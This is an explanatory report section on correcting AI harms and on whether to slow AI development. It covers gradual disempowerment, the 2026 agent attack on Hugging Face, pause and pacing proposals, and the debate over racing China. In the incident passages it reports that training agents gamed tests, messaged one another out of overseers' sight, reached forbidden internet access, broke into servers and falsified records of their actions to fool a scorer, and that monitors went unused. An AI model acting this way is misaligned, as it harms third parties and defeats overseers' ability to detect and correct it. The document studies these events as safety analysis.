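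The danger of publishing a model also depends on what is already public. If ten models can do the same dangerous thing, an eleventh adds little danger. The first release with a given dangerous ability matters most, and the company may not know what its model can do. Companies could offer a new model on their own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. As with the AI tutor, waiting would be worthwhile only if people used the time to learn something.

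### Losing the power to correct

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that requires neither an accident nor a rebellious AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people, to the extent that they do, because people have influence over them. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also have influence because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers who will follow orders. In the United States, payment for work has long made up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.

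If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil. Such a state can pay its army and its elite without taxing everyone else, so it has less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. It might also have automated police and soldiers, which would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

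People might not notice the change for a long time. Incomes could rise and public services improve while people gradually lost their say in how companies and governments work. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

The obvious correction would be to tax AI companies and share the money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) holds that much of the response would have to come after AI had spread, including ensuring that people can meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that redistribution would move the problem instead of solving it, because people would depend on the state for income when it no longer needed their taxes. AI companies could also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Nobody would have to plan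 this, because each company and government would be following its ordinary incentives.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out people who fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than earlier workers did. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, while China's Communist Party keeps tighter control of companies. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and different outcomes in different places, rather than a steady loss of power.

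History offers some support for this. Industrialisation gave factory owners great power, and workers responded by forming unions and winning new laws. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI could do their jobs, the employer could wait out the strike. The machine breakers, whose employers could already replace them with machines, had little lasting effect.

Resistance has the best chance while companies and governments still need people, which is also when there is least evidence of harm. This makes the Collingridge dilemma worse than usual, because people who wait for evidence may have less power to force a correction. People who waited for evidence about cars faced a more expensive correction, but they could still vote for one and expect the government to obey.

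Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for early signs that people are gradually losing influence to AI, such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. Their argument also depends on a long chain of predictions, and it fails if people remain necessary for enough kinds of work. Unlike a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of influence would give people years to measure whether it was happening.

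### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these arguments because a company lost control of its agents and people then had to correct the failure. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

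OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents computer security exercises, about a third of which were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Those that went on to attack Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how a program would score their work. Many recognised that the attack was wrong but took part anyway, while a few refused.

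They had also misunderstood the scoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program did not run the check they were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
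| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents crashes an internal OpenAI system |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the system, and agents find new ways to communicate and reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the last of them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity on its own systems |
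| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and announces this the next day |

Hugging Face itself noticed the attack, largely with the help of AI, and ended it in about two days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

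OpenAI was much slower. Its alert came eight days after the break-in and almost eight weeks after its staff first saw warning signs. The managers who dealt with the crash in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the crash as an ordinary security problem, repaired the system and let the tests resume. The detection step of the correction loop had worked in May, but the finding never reached the people who could act on it.

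OpenAI had a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates the monitor's performance a little, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring better at spotting such behaviour.

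OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and isolated its test systems more strictly. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

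OpenAI could lock the model away because it had never published the weights. The company expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Nobody could lock away an open model after a similar attack.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and excluded both its response and the later break-in to its systems. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, though a company has little reason to invent failures that make it look careless.

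### A warning or a lucky escape?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. For people who trust that harms can be corrected afterwards, it went roughly as it should, because the damage was bearable, the victim stopped the attack, and OpenAI learned which safeguards it lacked. Part of the remedy already existed. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during such tests.

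Others think luck limited the damage. One is 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that regards loss of control of AI as the world's most pressing problem. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that most of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July. Nobody knows why, and Hugging Face did not lock out the rest until the following day. The agents had also chosen a technology company with its own security team. A hospital or bank with weaker defences could have suffered far more.

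The agents had also caused trouble before July. Independent researchers found in September that OpenAI agents had made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. 80,000 Hours also reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier attack on RubyGems, a software service, though it described the agents' tasks there as benign. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) includes the missed chances to notice the trouble among its main complaints. The early failures were small, as people who think harms can be corrected during development expect, but OpenAI did not learn enough from them to prevent a bigger one.

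The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had the same problem as OpenAI. In August it reported that agents in its own laboratory had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning that "might be the last one we get". Compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, it felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is a personal impression, but it comes from one of the three people who investigated the incident.

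The investigation gives reason to fear that later warnings will be harder to see. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions to deceive the scoring program, not people. The examples that the investigators found were small and obvious, and more careful falsification might have escaped them. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI to analyse most of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

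The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Carlsmith proposes keeping the world strong compared with each AI system, but hundreds of agents that developers believe to be separate may have to count as one opponent.

Luck explains the limited damage better than OpenAI's safeguards do, because none of the safeguards stopped the attack and most of the agents quit for no known reason. People can still learn from an incident like this, and OpenAI made substantial changes afterwards. Those changes would probably stop the same attack, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may be different, and it is unknown how well the changes would work against them.

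A warning that does little damage can also be less persuasive. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which favours an immediate halt, observes that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because present harms are much smaller than the ones it predicts. The July attack did prompt proposals to slow AI development. A worse attack might have prompted stronger ones, but it would not be sensible to hope for one.

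### Which harms are hardest to correct?

The five kinds of AI harm differ in how easily people can see them and how much they can undo.

| Kind of harm | Can people see it? | Can people undo it or stop more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty product, such as the dosing chatbot | Usually, if somebody compares the right records | Not always for the victim, but a fix protects later users |
| Harm from a product that works as intended, such as dependence on a companion chatbot | Often late, because users like the product | Partly, though withdrawing the product can hurt users too |
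| Effects on work and institutions | Slowly, and the cause is hard to prove | Less and less, if people lose the power to demand change |
| Misuse | Yes for a ransom call, often not for stolen data | A company can cut off users of its servers, but not people with downloaded weights |
| Loss of control | Partly in July 2026, and less if AI systems hide what they do | Yes in July 2026, but not if an AI can stop people from intervening |

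Whether some harms can be corrected depends on choices people make beforehand. A company that keeps good logs can detect misuse more easily, and a school that keeps its teachers and old materials can still stop using an AI tutor. Nobody has yet shown that any such precaution would work against an AI far more capable than the people trying to correct it.

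## Does correction sometimes require slowing or stopping?

A halt can help people correct a harm if they use the time to find a remedy and can agree on when to start again. Biologists did this when they paused their gene experiments in 1974, and they resumed most of the work within a year. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slowing development, though not stopping it, to gain time for a similar purpose.

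### The pause in genetic engineering

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody had fallen ill from such work, but biologists didn't know what the bacteria would do if they escaped.

Berg dropped the plan, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the safeguards matched the danger, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the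 research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. It relaxed them in 1978 and again in the early 1980s, after years of experiments had harmed nobody.

The biologists at Asilomar, often cited by people who want to slow AI, had an easier task than AI developers would. They could identify dangerous experiments by their ingredients, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The biologists also had less to lose, since most of them worked at universities on public money and the technique had not yet produced anything to sell. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to reach in fields where many scientists work for companies.

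Others think the biologists overreacted. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it because the dangers turned out to be much smaller than the signatories had feared. Nobody could have known that in 1974, and the pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by seven months. Mistakenly halting a technology that a billion people use would do far more harm than that pause did.

### Pausing at a threshold

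A conditional pause is meant to avoid such mistakes by waiting for evidence of danger. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there. If the model reliably completes 80% of the steps, its developer must stop making more capable models until the developer can show that the danger will not arise.

In 2023, supporters of a conditional pause, which would be triggered by a test, preferred it to the immediate six-month halt proposed in that year's open letter. They argued that safety researchers would have more powerful models to study when the pause began, and that evidence of danger might persuade governments to make it last longer. More people might also accept it, because no company would have to stop immediately. But a conditional pause is harder to explain than a simple halt and easier for companies to game. The test could also miss a dangerous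 model, so supporters suggested setting the threshold well below the point of danger.

Several AI companies promised in their safety policies to delay development if a model had a certain ability and the safeguards required for it were not ready. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, called these promises "if-then commitments". An Anthropic researcher argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that people campaigning for a pause had no coherent policy, and that good company policies were a necessary first step. Critics replied that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would justify starting again.

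In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will determine how fast AI develops. If so, this was also true when Anthropic made the commitments. A commitment doesn't bind a company that can withdraw it when it becomes difficult to keep, so a conditional pause probably needs to be required by law or contract.

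### From pausing to pacing

Employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request in July 2026. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories in July and 1,386 by September, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

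The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down, because competition keeps each company and country from doing so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, warned that pacing development would work only if done internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

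Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good argument about safety research, and it resembles Belrose's case against a halt. But Bengio wanted time in 2023 because laws take years to write. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models, and a head start would have helped.

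Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Then companies in democracies, with help from their governments, would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, which they would have to find ways to verify.

### Five principles and a delay

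On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible US law based on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main details:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
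3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government paces the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Blocking a model until its safeguards catch up is a conditional pause. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay, but he seems to object to a general halt, not to holding back a particular model.

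Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft more effectively, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also paused model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

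### A limit on how capable AI may become

The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

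OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers often use its logarithm, called loss, which contains the same information. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that perplexity is a good measure of progress because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures to encourage others to do the same.

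Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with Anthropic's figures and three objections. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, companies measure loss after the first stage of training, so it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with an index of overall capability:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
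|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 the same, and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Companies could also change the measured loss by setting up training or formatting the test differently. The limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Experiments on o3 support this concern, because later stages of reinforcement learning made the model side more with its grader.

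Kaplan does not reject limits, and proposes combining several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These track the danger more closely but are harder to measure. Regulators applying an adaptive speed limit will face the same choice between ease of measurement and closeness to the danger, because the economists' theorems assume that somebody can measure the technology's scale.

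### How much time does a delay buy?

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's research continues. When the training run starts in January, its researchers can use whatever they have learned since November, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

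A waiting period does more, because each new model helps to build the next one and every generation has to wait. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain:

| Waiting period before a new model may help to build the next | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

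Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position, while Lifland is estimating how much time it gives everyone else. The delay could be worthwhile even if it gives everyone else no extra time. A company can't take back stolen model weights, so it makes sense to improve security before creating them.

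Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could check this if Anthropic showed them its plans from before the decision.

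The AI Futures Project wants a full pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. The United States does not have a lead of many years over China, so it cannot take that long unless China slows down too. A pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

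A coordinated halt would need technical preparation. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) urge governments to consider this preparation before they need it. A halt would also be risky because China could use it to catch up, and the United States would then have given up part of a lead that Amodei puts at six to 12 months at most.

### What would people lose?

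Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI could bring such cures forward, more people would die with each year of delay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how long a delay is worthwhile for people alive today. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses the result in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If safe superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, another year of delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

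Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and safety research cuts it by five percentage points in the first year, three in the second, one in the third and half a point in the fourth. People alive today should then want a three-year delay. The starting risk matters much less than how fast it falls. Bostrom therefore supports a delay of a few years at most, even if the risk starts at 99%.

Carlsmith objects that this leaves out future generations. For humanity as a whole, the drawback of waiting is the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime. Carlsmith puts that risk at roughly 0.1% a year, so in the same example the fourth year would be worthwhile too. But the calculation also weakens the case of campaigners who want AI development to stop until somebody proves it safe, since the last small reductions in risk may not justify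 the extra delay.

The case for slowing down depends heavily on how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows. People who think the risk is tiny can reasonably conclude that any delay does more harm than good. The benefits of faster development are also uncertain, because a cure still has to go through clinical trials, and less capable AI might find many of the same cures.

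### Would rivals slow down too?

Many opponents of slowing expect China to carry on regardless. Carlsmith argues that racing is not necessarily always the best choice for each country. If it were, this objection would be decisive. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first in a rush, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose also that you value a future led by your country at 100, one led by the rival at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at zero, and that each country is equally likely to win if both rush.

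| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 33 | 50 |
| You go slowly | 16 | 63 |

If each government's best choice is to do what its rival does, two governments could agree to go slowly, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. But a government that expects its rival to rush will rush too, and so cause the race it feared.

Beliefs about the risk matter more than the agreement. If the rival's leaders think rushing carries only a 5% risk of extinction, rushing first is worth 95 to them, and they will do it whatever you do. So evidence about the risk, such as the July attack, may do more than diplomacy to bring about an agreement. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two governments share such evidence.

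Governments would also have to check that nobody was cheating. They can watch large data centres and the few companies that make advanced chips, but new training methods are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but judging by these figures, a pause could hold for a few years, not decades.

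Restarting could be as hard as stopping. An international body would have to judge whether the next American model was safe, and its Chinese members might pass what they learned to a secret project at home. Preventing all secret research would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. A body with that much power over AI could also abuse it, or help one country dominate the rest. This risk matters to people who fear a loss of human control over AI, because citizens could find such a body as hard to remove as an AI that had escaped control.

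### Who gains from a slower race?

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for voicing this concern when he runs one of the biggest AI companies and could act on it. Costly tests and licences could also keep smaller competitors out. Amodei's November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for responsibility was worth a great deal to the company.

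The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are not slowing down enough. Anthropic says it has to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that staying near the front also makes others race, and that the practices they copy are still inadequate.

A selfish motive does not make a proposal wrong, and the companies have also taken some steps that put them at a disadvantage. After an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September. According to Constantin, the company says it did this "at a real competitive cost". But the companies' motives are a good reason not to let them write the rules or set the limits themselves.

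Companies that agree to slow down may also break the law. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get worse products. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

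Their caution is sensible, since a broad exemption could protect an ordinary cartel. A law that set the same limits for every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. But passing a law would take much longer than holding a meeting of a few chief executives, and even that meeting might not produce an agreement. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace AI, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

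### Building the brakes first

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, complained in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people dismissed slowing AI as impossible before thinking about it. Some of them hoped to build a machine that would remake the world, yet considered it unrealistic to coordinate many people. Grace argued that the first guess about slowing should be a strong "probably" and that people should examine the options before rejecting them, but did not claim that slowing was right. Many people have since examined the options, and the objections about China, cheating and concentrated power have held up better than the claim that nobody would ever agree to slow down.

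Carlsmith accepts most of these objections but still wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down. Carlsmith thinks that with ideal coordination, the world would probably spend at least a few extra years on safety before building superintelligence. In the real world, a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, so governments should decide case by case. They can do that only if they have already built ways to monitor computing power, judge safety and enforce a stop.

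Carlsmith also disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety research to work almost entirely on slowing AI. A three-year slowdown would be of little use if nobody spent the time learning how to make the next models safe. It would also need rules for restarting development at each new level of capability, because a model that passed this year's tests would be poor evidence about the safety of next year's model.
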